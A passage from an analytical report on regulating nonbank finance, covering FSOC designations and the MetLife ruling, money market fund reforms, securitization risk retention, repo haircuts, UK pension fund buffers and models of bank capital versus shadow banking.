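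Supervisors can instead accept that a nonbank is independent and limit how much a bank lends to it, as Admati and colleagues suggested. Since 2019 the Basel standard has capped a bank's exposure to any one counterparty, or group of connected ones, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital. If Citigroup's conduits had been treated as one group in 2007, the bank's exposure to them would have been about four times that limit.

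A limit on lending to each borrower doesn't limit a bank's total lending to nonbanks. A bank could lend 10% of its Tier 1 capital to each of fifteen private credit funds that lend to similar software companies. Since 2017 the European Banking Authority has therefore also asked EU banks to limit their total exposure to lightly regulated nonbanks. These limits don't remove the 20% risk weight that makes lending to a private credit vehicle attractive.

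US regulators have also put pressure on banks through supervision. American Banker's *Regulators are taking on nonbanks* describes how the Federal Reserve urged banks to examine their trading partners more carefully and demand enough collateral, citing the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos. The Fed also added the failure of a major nonbank to its 2024 stress tests. These measures protect banks, but do much less for a nonbank's other lenders or the companies that rely on it for credit.

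### The power to designate a nonbank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let US authorities regulate nonbanks directly. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury Secretary chairs and whose ten voting members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators. The council can designate a nonbank as systemically important by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company, which must follow rules on capital, debt and liquidity and plan for its own failure.

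The council can designate only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial activities. It must find that either the company's "material financial distress" or the nature of its business could threaten US financial stability. In designating GE Capital and MetLife, it relied on the first test and considered whether the company's lenders could suffer losses, whether forced sales could push down the prices of assets that others hold, and whether customers could lose a service that nobody else could quickly provide.

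GE Capital, the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric, raised these concerns. According to FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016), the company had $43 billion of commercial paper outstanding in 2013, more than any other participant in the US market. Money market funds held a significant amount of it. The council feared that if GE Capital got into trouble, some of those funds would fall below $1.00 a share and set off a wider run, as the Reserve Primary Fund had done in 2008.

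### What the designated firms changed

| Company | Designated | Released | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017, by a divided council | It had sold billions of dollars of assets |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016, by a unanimous council | It had more than halved its assets |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018, by the council | Its assets had grown, but the council saw less danger in them |
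| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016, by a court | It had announced plans to separate much of its US retail business |

GE Capital made the largest changes. It sold about $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%, according to *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. The Federal Reserve postponed some of the company's new requirements until 2018. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, described this as a kind of "suspended designation".

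It is less clear that designation caused the sales. SEC chair Paul Atkins said in a statement (SEC, 2025) that General Electric had sold the business specifically to avoid the burdens of designation. GE presented the sales as part of a plan to become a "more focused digital industrial company". Both motives may have mattered. GE Capital had also needed government guarantees for its debt during the crisis, so investors had their own reasons to want it smaller.

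Wells Fargo bought a large part of GE Capital's commercial lending business, and Goldman Sachs's bank took over its remaining US deposits. But GE sold Antares, which lent to companies owned by private equity firms, to Canada's national pension investor for $12 billion, and Antares became a major private credit lender. So designation may have helped move some risky lending from a supervised firm to a less regulated one, but the new owner had long-term money, which made a run less likely.

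A majority of the council no longer considered AIG, an insurer that had received a $182 billion bailout, critical to the financial system (Schroeder and Price, 2017, *U.S. regulatory council votes to remove AIG's systemically risky label*). Six members voted to release it from federal oversight, three voted against, and the chair of the SEC recused himself. The law requires the approval of two thirds of the voting members then serving. Six is two thirds of nine but not of ten, and the regulators disagreed over whether the vote was legal, according to Fox Business' *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight*.

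The AIG vote didn't follow party lines exactly, because Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve chair appointed by President Obama, voted with the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary.

Prudential's release from designation is the hardest to attribute to anything the company did. Its assets had grown from about $700 billion at the end of 2012 to more than $800 billion. The council relied mainly on a new analysis of how trouble at the insurer would spread, and on closer state supervision of the whole group. A designated firm could therefore be released because it shrank or because the council changed its assessment, which weakens the incentive to shrink.

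### Why a court released MetLife

The Financial Stability Oversight Council notified MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the insurer for designation. It voted 9–1 to designate MetLife 17 months later, after 12 staff meetings and more than 21,000 pages of submissions from the company. MetLife sued. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rejected MetLife's claim that its foreign insurance business made it ineligible, but the judge rescinded the designation on three other grounds.

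The first was about the council's 2012 guidance, which divided its analysis into six categories. Three of them, including debt and reliance on short-term funding, were meant to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council used all six only to assess what would happen if distress occurred, and denied that it had changed its approach. US agencies can change a policy, but they have to acknowledge the change and give reasons.

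Second, the council had not shown that the damage would be severe. It added up what other firms had at stake without estimating what they would lose. For example, it noted that investors in $30.6 billion of MetLife-backed securities could lose money but did not estimate how much. It also refused to deduct $48.7 billion of collateral from its exposure figures, arguing that lenders who sold the collateral could push down prices and hurt other holders. That was possible, but the council did not estimate how far prices would fall or how much other holders would lose.

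Third, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which claimed it would be billions of dollars. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision against an environmental regulator that had ignored costs. The benefits of designation were uncertain, and nobody could calculate the cost with much confidence because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its rules for designated insurers.

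The council could have fixed the first two problems by following its guidance or openly changing it. The point about costs was harder to address. Jack Lew, the Treasury Secretary, objected that the law didn't call for a formal cost-benefit analysis. The law professor Hal Scott defended the ruling in The Washington Times (2016), arguing that the council had broken its own rules. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court settled the dispute.

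### Three reversals and no new designations

The council has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third rewrite. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) sets out the latest proposal and how it differs from earlier versions:

| Guidance | Must it try activity-based measures first? | Does it assess the likelihood of distress? | Does it weigh costs and benefits? | What counts as a threat? |
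|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | Yes, as the court read it | No | Significant damage to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | No | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |

In 2019, under President Trump, the council argued that it should address risks across a whole market before singling out one company, because singling out a company could distort competition. It also wanted to rely on the regulators who already knew the companies. In 2023, under President Biden, it stopped putting the market-wide approach first so that it could respond to a threat from any source.

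In March 2026, the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed returning to its 2019 approach, saying that burdensome regulation can itself endanger stability by holding back growth. A company would generally get 180 days to reduce its risks before the council designated it, according to Lofchie in *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*.

Much of the dispute is about whether the council should have to estimate the chance that a company will get into trouble. In a simple form, the sum is:

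Yearly benefit = chance of distress in a year × damage to the economy × share of the damage that designation prevents

Suppose distress at an insurer would do $500 billion of damage and designation would prevent a fifth of it. If the yearly chance of distress is 1%, the benefit is $1 billion a year. If the chance is 0.1%, the benefit is $100 million. If designation costs $300 million a year, the council should designate the insurer only in the first case. But it is very hard to tell 1% from 0.1% for a company that has never come close to failing. The council says it would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely. That would make designation easier, but a company could still challenge the council's estimate in court.

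Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups object in their *Comment to FSOC* that the council's proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and wants Congress to pass a related bill. The council was still working on the final version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's meeting that month.

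The reversals have so far changed little in practice. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a group of government inspectors, found that the council did not select any company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. Its designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met. The inspectors accepted that other committees had watched for threats in the meantime. They did not judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, because the council was already planning to replace it.

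### Is designation a good tool?

The best argument for designation is that it covers the whole balance sheet. GE Capital was dangerous because it combined $43 billion of commercial paper with a large portfolio of loans and leases that it might have had to sell quickly. A rule covering only one of these could have missed the danger. Designation also gives a company a reason to shrink or rely less on short-term funding, although Prudential shows that a company doesn't have to.

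But designation is slow, as the MetLife case shows, and a change of administration can undo it. It is also poorly suited to a risk spread across many firms. The 164 BDCs might all be too small to designate, even if they all drew on their bank credit lines in the same week.

Atkins objects that the Federal Reserve lacks expertise in these businesses and that its main tool, capital standards, is meaningless for asset managers, insurers and investment funds. The point about capital standards is reasonable for a fund whose investors bear the losses, but wrong for insurers, which promise fixed payments and already face capital requirements from state regulators.

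Some critics also worry that designation leads creditors to expect a state rescue, which would undermine the council's legal purpose of ending such expectations. But companies would presumably want the label if it brought a valuable guarantee. MetLife went to court to remove it, and its shares rose about 5% on the day it won. Investors apparently thought the burdens of designation outweighed any subsidy, though a smaller subsidy may still have existed.

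Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, suggested a "tripwire" under which the council would consider designating nonbanks that crossed certain thresholds, according to American Banker. This would make the process more predictable, but companies would also know exactly how large they could grow without attracting attention.

### Does moving the line create a new edge?

*Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023) describes a recurring pattern in the history of American banking law. Firms that don't have to follow bank rules start to compete with banks. Banks respond by demanding rules for their rivals or looser ones for themselves. Eventually a scandal or crisis leads lawmakers to extend bank rules to more firms, often with exemptions for existing ones.

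When Congress extended bank rules to companies that own banks, each extension left a gap that firms then used. In 1956 Congress regulated companies that owned two or more banks, and many large banks then set up holding companies that owned only one. In 1970 Congress extended the rules to those companies too, but it defined a bank as a firm that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. Companies began buying banks and having them drop one of the two activities, and these banks became known as "nonbank banks".

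Congress closed the gap for nonbank banks in 1987, but let existing ones continue and exempted certain industrial loan companies, most of them in Utah. Industrial loan companies' assets grew from less than $4 billion that year to more than $140 billion in 2004. Their owners included the investment bank Merrill Lynch and General Electric.

Di Lucido and colleagues conclude that the US regulatory perimeter is now broader and more complex than ever, and arguably easier to get through. Still, each of these laws brought in firms that had been outside it, so a new gap doesn't mean that an extension failed. An extension's success depends on how much business and risk moves outside the rules through the next gap.

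Precise definitions were especially easy to avoid. A company could own one bank instead of two, or a bank could sell the expected loss on a conduit and keep nearly all the risk. The 2010 accounting test is harder to avoid because it depends on a judgement about who controls a vehicle and who is exposed to it. The council also relied on judgement when it designated MetLife, but lost in court. The accounting test has lasted longer, perhaps partly because companies and their auditors apply it to every vehicle, so regulators don't have to single out a firm and win a vote.

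## How did regulators write rules for activities instead of firms?

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2026 proposal would have US regulators try activity-based measures before they single out a firm. Supporters usually justify such measures with the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation", meaning that a bank and a fund that do the same dangerous thing should follow the same rule. Since 2010, regulators have applied versions of this idea to money market funds, securitization, borrowing against securities, and leverage in general. But some of the most effective rules covered the whole balance sheet of every fund of a given kind.

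### What the slogan gets right

An activity-based rule still applies when a business moves to another kind of firm. But IMF staff (2014) pointed out that a firm can get around such a rule by switching to a similar activity the rule doesn't cover. An investor who faces a limit on borrowing to buy shares can instead sign a swap, in which a bank typically buys the shares and passes on the gains and losses. Archegos built its positions largely through such swaps.

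In 2017 the US Treasury recommended that regulators focus on risky activities rather than large firms. Insurers had long wanted this, according to *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how the Financial Stability Board soon stopped updating its list of systemically important insurers and planned to look at insurers' activities instead.

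Regulating activities is awkward in the United States because many agencies share the work. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a firm itself, but it can only recommend a rule on an activity, and the agency responsible need not follow it. By the time the council lifted the last firm's designation, it had made only one such recommendation, on money market funds in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*.

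### Three attempts to stop runs on money market funds

The SEC has rewritten the rules for money market funds three times since the run of 2008:

| Adopted | Main changes for prime funds | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | At least 10% of assets must turn into cash within a day and 30% within a week; average maturity capped at 60 days instead of 90 | No large move out of prime funds, but a slow run in 2011 |
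| 2014, in force from October 2016 | Share prices of institutional funds must float; any prime fund may block withdrawals or charge for them if its weekly liquid assets fall below 30% | About $1.2 trillion moved to government funds; a run in March 2020 |
| 2023 | No more blocking of withdrawals; institutional funds must charge for them on days of heavy outflows; minimums raised to 25% and 50% | Assets of institutional prime funds roughly halved |

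The 2010 rules made the funds' assets safer but kept the fixed $1.00 share price. In the summer of 2011, fears about European government debt led investors to withdraw more than $170 billion from prime funds in about two months.

The SEC tried to make money market fund shares less like deposits with its 2014 rules. Investors who wanted something like a deposit moved to government funds, which kept the fixed price and didn't have to adopt the new restrictions. *Investors' Appetite for Money-Like Assets* (Cipriani, La Spada and Mulder, 2017) found that prime and municipal funds lost about 65% of their assets between January 2015 and February 2017. Government funds grew from a third of the industry to three quarters, while the industry's total size barely changed.

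Investors who moved from prime and municipal funds to government funds mostly stayed with the same fund manager. For each dollar that left a manager's prime and municipal funds, its government funds gained about 81 cents in the same month. In the 2008 run, by contrast, investors often left the manager as well. This is good evidence that the new rules caused the move, rather than something else such as worries about company debt. The evidence is stronger because managers converted some funds themselves. Fidelity turned $130 billion of prime funds into government funds in December 2015.

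Banks and companies that had borrowed from prime funds had to find other lenders. Three-month LIBOR, then a benchmark for lending between banks, rose by about 0.20 percentage points between early July and late September 2016, according to *OFR Monitor Shows Accelerating Shift to Government Money Market Funds* (Schreft, 2016). Meanwhile, government funds bought more debt from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders whose main customers are banks, so some of the money probably still reached banks, but with an implied government guarantee.

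Liberty Street Economics' *Money Market Funds and the New SEC Regulation* (2017) concluded that the shift from prime to government funds had made runs less likely, because government funds hold safer assets and had no run in 2008. That seems right for the industry as a whole, but the shift did not make runs less likely at the prime funds that remained.

### How a safeguard sped up a run

The 2014 rules let a prime fund block withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2%, if its liquid assets, those that would turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets. For example, a fund with $100 million of assets might have $40 million of liquid assets. If investors withdrew $15 million and the fund paid them from its liquid assets, it would have $25 million of liquid assets out of $85 million, or 29%. Investors who saw this coming had good reason to leave before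 the ratio reached 30%. Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, warned of this in 2014, and the rules passed by three votes to two.

In March 2020, institutional investors withdrew about 30% of their money from US prime funds in two weeks. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that withdrawals sped up as a fund approached the 30% threshold, below which it could block withdrawals or charge a fee. This didn't happen in 2008, when funds faced similar withdrawals but had no threshold. A fund's daily liquid assets didn't predict withdrawals in 2020, although investors worried only about getting cash quickly should have cared about those most. Only one fund fell below the threshold, and it did neither.

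*Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020) compared dollar funds based outside the United States, only some of which could restrict withdrawals. The funds that could not restrict withdrawals lost 1.3 percentage points less of their assets per day. They also had floating prices, while the others could keep a constant price, so pricing might explain the difference. But Li and colleagues found no significant link between withdrawals and floating prices among US funds, which makes the restrictions the likelier explanation.

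Even so, the restrictions worsened the run but did not cause it. Prime funds had suffered a run of similar size in 2008 without them. The threshold also discouraged managers from using the assets they had set aside for an emergency. In March 2020 they mostly sold less liquid assets instead, which may have worsened the market's cash shortage, according to *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*.

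The SEC (2023) removed funds' power to block withdrawals and ended the link between fees and liquid assets. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. If investors take $60 million out of a $1 billion fund, and selling a proportional slice of its assets would cost 0.10%, those who leave pay $60,000 in total. Under the old rules, those who stayed would have borne that cost, which gave investors another reason to leave early.

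The fund industry opposes the fee. ICI's *Sold Under False Pretenses* argues that the fee is complex, that its 5% trigger has no basis in data, and that it could cause trouble when a fund first has to charge it. By ICI's count, the number of institutional prime funds open to the public fell from 25 to 9 between June 2023 and October 2024. Assets in all institutional prime funds, including those that managers run for their own clients or other funds, fell from $631 billion to $322 billion. The SEC's *Money Market Funds Statistics* (2024) gives a similar total of $337 billion for the end of October 2024, though its split between public and nonpublic funds is very different.

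By 2 December 2026, institutional prime funds held $246 billion, about 3% of the industry's $8.08 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Money Market Fund Assets Rise $96.74 Billion to $8.08 Trillion* (2026). Much less money is now exposed to that kind of run, whether or not the fee works in a crisis. Government funds held $6.69 trillion and lend a lot of it through repos secured on government debt. Some of this cash passes through dealers to hedge funds, so part of the risk depends on how much hedge funds can borrow against their bonds.

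### Keeping 5% of a securitization

A lender that sells all its loans has less reason to care whether the borrowers repay. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore required firms that securitize loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, and US agencies finished the rule in 2014. A firm can comply by keeping 5% of every class of claims on the loans, or a first-loss stake worth 5% of the total.

These two options give the firm quite different incentives. On a $500 million pool, either stake is worth about $25 million. If the loans lose $25 million, a firm with 5% of every class loses about $1.25 million, while a firm with the first-loss stake loses roughly the full $25 million. Congress had written the rule largely because of home loans, but the agencies exempted mortgages that met certain tests of the borrower's ability to repay, and those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. These exemptions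 covered most American home loans.

The managers of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) objected most to the 5% requirement. A typical manager buys company loans in the open market for the CLO and never owns them. If the manager earns 0.5% a year for managing the $500 million pool, the required $25 million stake equals ten years of fees. Many managers raised the money from outside investors, so they had less than 5% of the pool's value at risk themselves.

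In February 2018 a federal appeals court sided with their trade association. The law required firms to "retain" part of the risk, and the court held that a manager can't retain risk it never held. The court based its ruling on the wording of the law and didn't decide whether such managers pick loans carelessly.

It is hard to show that the ruling made much difference to the size of the market. Managers had already issued about $118 billion of new US CLOs in 2017, the first full year under the rule, up from roughly $72 billion in 2016. A private credit firm that securitizes loans it made itself must still keep 5%, so two vehicles with similar loans can face different rules because of who owned the loans first. The European Union applies its own 5% rule to both kinds of vehicle.

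### Haircuts and the clearing of Treasury trades

In a repo, the haircut determines how large a position an investor can build with its own money:

Largest position = investor's own money ÷ haircut

With $2 million and a haircut of 2%, a hedge fund can hold $100 million of bonds. With a haircut of 4% it can hold $50 million, and with no haircut its own money doesn't limit how much it can hold. A minimum haircut should also make a panic milder. If lenders who demanded 1% in good times suddenly demand 6%, the owner of $100 million of bonds has to find another $5 million. If a minimum had kept the haircut at 4% or above, the owner would need at most $2 million more.

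The Financial Stability Board agreed minimum haircuts in 2014 for loans from banks to nonbanks, and extended them to loans between nonbanks a year later. The minimum is 4% for corporate bonds with more than ten years to run and 6% for shares in a main index. Most member countries had not put the minimums into force a decade later. The minimums also leave out government bonds, which hedge funds use as collateral for some of their largest borrowing. In a 2022 pilot survey of repos that don't go through a clearinghouse, the OFR found that lenders took no haircut on about 70% of those backed by Treasuries. Lenders took less risk than this suggests, because a dealer often sets collateral for all of a client's trades together.

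US regulators have relied on central clearing for this market instead. In December 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that will require most Treasury repos, and many purchases and sales, to go through a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse borrows from every lender, lends to every borrower, and collects collateral from its members. If a dealer borrows $10 billion from a money market fund and lends it to a hedge fund against the same bonds, both loans are with the clearinghouse and can cancel out on the dealer's balance sheet. Clearing can therefore reduce the equity that the leverage ratio requires of the dealer. It can also make it harder for a client to borrow without posting collateral worth more than the loan.

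In February 2025 the SEC postponed the deadlines by a year, to the end of 2026 for purchases and sales and to June 2027 for repos. It is too early to say how much hedge funds will reduce their borrowing. The rule concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, which then needs strict regulation as a firm.

### British pension funds after 2022

Many British pension funds must make payments decades from now, and the value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To offset this, they buy long-term government bonds, called gilts, often with borrowed money so that they can also invest elsewhere. The industry calls this liability-driven investment.

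Suppose a fund holds £100 million of gilts and borrowed £70 million to buy them. If a rise of one percentage point in gilt yields cuts the value of the bonds by about 20%, the fund loses £20 million of its own £30 million. It must then find more collateral or sell gilts. On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and long-term yields rose by more than a point within days. Many funds sold at once, which pushed yields up further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts to break the cycle.

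The Bank then recommended that such funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, on top of what they need for ordinary market moves. The UK Pensions Regulator added this to its guidance in April 2023. Regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the pooled funds are based, set a minimum of 3 percentage points in 2024.

For the example fund, a rise of 2.5 points would cost about £50 million. (The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because each further point takes less off the price.) The fund would need at least £50 million of its own money instead of £30 million, so it could borrow at most 50% of the value of its assets, down from 70%. In January 2025 the yield on 30-year gilts reached its highest level since 1998 without a repeat of the forced sales. That is encouraging, but yields rose more slowly than in 2022, so the buffers have not yet been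 tested by a rise as fast as that one.

### Recommendations without data

The Financial Stability Board has urged its members to address these weaknesses more generally. In December 2023 it recommended that funds set withdrawal terms to match how quickly they can sell their assets, and pass the costs of selling on to the investors who leave. In December 2024 it asked nonbanks to prepare for sudden demands for collateral. In July 2025 it recommended that authorities choose from a range of measures for dealing with leverage, including minimum haircuts, central clearing and direct limits on a fund's borrowing.

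The recommendations don't bind anyone, and adoption is patchy. The European Union has gone further than most. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, a fund that makes loans can have assets of up to 1.75 times its investors' money if investors can withdraw, and up to three times if they can't. The median perpetual BDC in the United States is already at about the lower limit. But in November the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) was still calling for a policy on nonbanks that considers the whole system. The Federal Reserve reported the same month that hedge fund leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to the Chinese news report *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

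Private credit is a harder case because authorities often can't tell who is doing it. The Financial Stability Board found no standard definition of private credit in the official reports of the countries it surveyed. National authorities had to rely on proxies and market intelligence, and their list included trust companies, insurers and pension funds as well as private credit funds. A more detailed reporting form was meant to give American regulators better data on hedge funds and other private funds, but by September 2025 they had postponed it three times.

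Missing data weakens activity-based rules more than entity-based ones. A bank supervisor has a list of licensed banks and can ask each of them for figures, but a regulator applying a rule to everyone who makes private loans first has to find the lenders.

### Can a rule on one activity stop a run?

In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) argue that the slogan hides the most important choice. They classify a rule by what regulators look at when setting it. The 5% duty is activity-based because it refers only to the securitization, while a capital requirement is entity-based because it compares a bank's equity with all its risky assets.

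Critics of activity-based rules mainly argue that insolvency and runs usually come from a combination of activities. Suppose two funds each borrow $95 million against $100 million of the same bonds, a haircut of 5%. The first fund also has $50 million in cash, while the second has no other assets. If the bonds fall by 8%, the first fund can still repay its loan, but the second is insolvent. A haircut rule treats the two funds identically because it doesn't take their other assets into account.

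Borio and colleagues accept that activity-based rules work better where an activity can break down even when the firms are sound, as when a payment system fails. They recommend combining these rules with firm-based ones, but object to rules of either kind that protect each firm separately. A fund that hoards cash to meet its own liquidity minimum, or a lender that demands more collateral in a panic, may make itself safer but the market worse.

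Under this classification, the liquidity minimums for money market funds are entity-based because they apply to a fund's whole balance sheet. The British buffers are also entity-based. Yet the Congressional Research Service described the money fund reforms as activity-based, and the council uses the term the same way when it contrasts market-wide rules with designation. They use it for rules that don't require regulators to single out a firm, whereas the classification depends on whether a rule considers everything the firm owns and owes. A rule for every fund of a certain kind can avoid the problem of singling out firms and keep the advantage of covering the whole balance sheet. But the law must be able to define that kind of fund, which is one reason this approach suits money market funds better than private credit.

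US regulators already have much of the legal power they need to write rules for activities. Rauterberg and Zhang (2025), in *Shadow Banking and Securities Law*, note that banking law defines a bank narrowly, while securities law defines its subjects so broadly that it covers most shadow banking. The definition of a security includes "any note", for example. They agree that bank-style regulation is the right approach in principle, but bank regulators lack clear authority over nonbanks, and attempts to give it to them have stalled. The SEC can extend regulation to shadow banking without waiting for Congress.

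This is a persuasive answer to who could act, but it doesn't refute Borio and colleagues, because the SEC has been most effective where it has regulated the balance sheets of funds. Rauterberg and Zhang themselves call the case for using securities law "uneasy", because the SEC's mandate and tools are limited and it may not be good at designing rules against future crises. The money fund reforms justify that worry, since the SEC's second attempt made the next run worse. Its powers are also uneven. It can regulate money market funds in detail but has only limited and indirect authority over hedge funds, which have been borrowing more.

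## Is the financial system safer despite the shift, and should bank rules be loosened?

The financial system as a whole can get safer even as lending moves out of banks, so the growth of nonbanks does not prove that the rules backfired. US regulators are nevertheless about to lower bank capital requirements, partly to bring lending back to banks. Whether that is a good idea depends on the total risk in the system, which is much harder to measure than who made a loan.

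### A model where shadow banking grows and risk falls

*Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt, 2021) fits a model of the US economy in which commercial banks and shadow banks hold the same assets. Commercial banks have insured deposits and face a capital requirement. Shadow banks issue uninsured short-term debt and suffer occasional runs, and the government may rescue them. Households accept low interest on both deposits and shadow bank debt because they can use them much like money.

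A higher capital requirement makes commercial banks borrow less, so fewer of them fail. It also has two opposing effects on how much shadow banks borrow. Deposit insurance gives commercial banks cheap funding, and shadow banks borrow heavily to offer their shareholders a matching return. A higher requirement reduces the commercial banks' advantage, so shadow banks have less need to borrow. But it also leads commercial banks to supply fewer deposits, so savers accept lower interest on shadow banks' debt, which encourages shadow banks to borrow more.

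In the fitted model, the second effect outweighs the first. Doubling the requirement from 10% to 20% raises shadow banks' share of all debt by 6.9% of its starting level, and more of them default. But the losses avoided through fewer commercial bank failures exceed the losses from additional shadow bank failures. Households do best at 16%, and they are better off at any requirement above 10% and up to 30% than at 10%.

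Begenau and Landvoigt also ran simpler versions of the model:

| What the model includes | Best requirement | Gain in household welfare over 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks only | 15% | 0.071% |
| Also shadow banks that never suffer runs | 14% | 0.035% |
| Also runs, riskier shadow banks and possible rescues | 15% | 0.047% |
| Also savers who pay more for money-like debt when it is scarce | 16% | 0.054% |

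In the model, the best capital requirement for commercial banks is higher when shadow banks are fragile than when they are safe, although one might expect fragile shadow banks to be a reason for looser bank rules. The gains from the higher requirement are tiny, so the model is better evidence that raising requirements can still help when some activity moves to shadow banks than that 16% is the right level.

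### What the 16% depends on

Every bank in the model holds the same assets, so there are no risk weights to exploit, and banks can't shed their safe loans and keep the risky ones. The 16% therefore can't be converted directly into a ratio under the Basel rules.

The model's treatment of runs is more worrying. Runs occur at random, and their probability doesn't rise as shadow banks grow or borrow more, although heavier borrowing does make a run more damaging. The estimate of how often shadow banks default also uses bond data from only 2018 and 2019, two calm years.

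The model's shadow banks also get their debt funding from households, whereas real ones often borrow from banks or rely on bank guarantees. Adding those links to the model would probably reduce the estimated gain, because commercial banks would bear some of the shadow banks' losses.

Begenau and Landvoigt count as shadow banks only nonbanks with short-term debt that investors can run on, which leaves out most private credit. By that definition, shadow banking shrank after 2008. In their simulation of those years, higher capital requirements raised its share by about 1 percentage point, but the share still fell by 10 points because investors had learned about runs and expected fewer rescues.

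### A model with the opposite answer

Patrick Fève, Alban Moura and Olivier Pierrard studied a different rule, the countercyclical buffer, in *Shadow Banking and Financial Regulation* (2019). This buffer is extra capital that regulators require while credit is booming. In their estimated model of the US economy, a buffer that covered only traditional banks would have made the boom and bust around 2007–08 larger, because credit would have moved to shadow banks. A buffer that covered both traditional and shadow credit would have steadied the economy.

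The two results are compatible because Fève and colleagues measured how much the economy swings when a requirement moves with the cycle, while Begenau and Landvoigt measured the long-run effect of a permanently higher one. A buffer that rises in a boom constrains banks just when nonbanks can expand most easily. The American proposals would change the permanent level, so Begenau and Landvoigt's result is more relevant to them, and it points towards higher requirements.

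### March 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic tested banks and nonbanks at the same time. Companies drew on their bank credit lines, and business lending by US banks rose by nearly $500 billion in three weeks (Li, Strahan and Zhang, *Banks as Lenders of First Resort*, 2020). A large inflow of deposits helped banks meet this demand.

Nonbanks whose funders could withdraw their money did much worse. Investors ran on prime money market funds and pulled money out of bond funds. Hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money had to sell, and so many holders sold at once that even the Treasury market stopped working properly.

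The Federal Reserve's Treasury holdings rose by more than $1 trillion in the four weeks after 11 March. The Fed also promised for the first time to buy corporate bonds, and this calmed the market so much that the Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion of them.

This fits Begenau and Landvoigt's model, in which safer banks operate alongside fragile shadow banks, but the central bank absorbed much of the shock. It is also a poor test of bank capital, because Congress gave households and companies about $2 trillion of support, which prevented many loan losses. The rescue may also have encouraged later risk-taking. In the model, the chance of a rescue strongly affects how much shadow banks borrow, so a few successful rescues could increase the danger more than raising bank capital requirements by a few percentage points would.

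Srinivasan and Huther, two economists at the American Bankers Association, draw a different lesson. They argue that capital rules discouraged banks from buying Treasuries when others were selling, which forced the Federal Reserve to step in. The argument has some merit. On 1 April 2020 the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded Treasuries and central bank reserves from large banks' leverage ratio to give those banks more room. But this argument concerns a ratio that ignores risk, and it doesn't support lower requirements for risky company loans.

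### The bank failures of 2023

Three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened in the spring of 2023, and they were caused by risk that had stayed in the banks. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $210 billion of assets, had bought long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were low. By the end of 2022, rising rates had caused losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. Its capital ratios looked healthy because it didn't have to deduct those losses from its capital.

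Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits exceeded the insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next day. The government then promised to repay every depositor there and at Signature Bank, insured or not. First Republic failed in May.

These failures weaken the assumption that loans become safer when they move back to banks. In 2019, regulators had exempted banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size from some rules, which in its case included the liquidity coverage ratio. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also the weaker rules and supervisors who were slow to act.

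### How private credit funds do in stress tests

Private credit funds look resilient in published tests. Chernenko and colleagues simulated a recession and found that business development companies came out of it with far more capital than banks. The Federal Reserve found in 2025 that large banks could also withstand heavy losses on their lending to nonbanks in a severe recession.

Srinivasan and Huther call private credit funds "poorly capitalized", but data on business development companies contradict this. Their point that locking up investors' money does not always protect funds is stronger. In the British pension fund crisis of 2022, the pressure came from trading partners demanding collateral, so stopping investors from withdrawing would not have helped.

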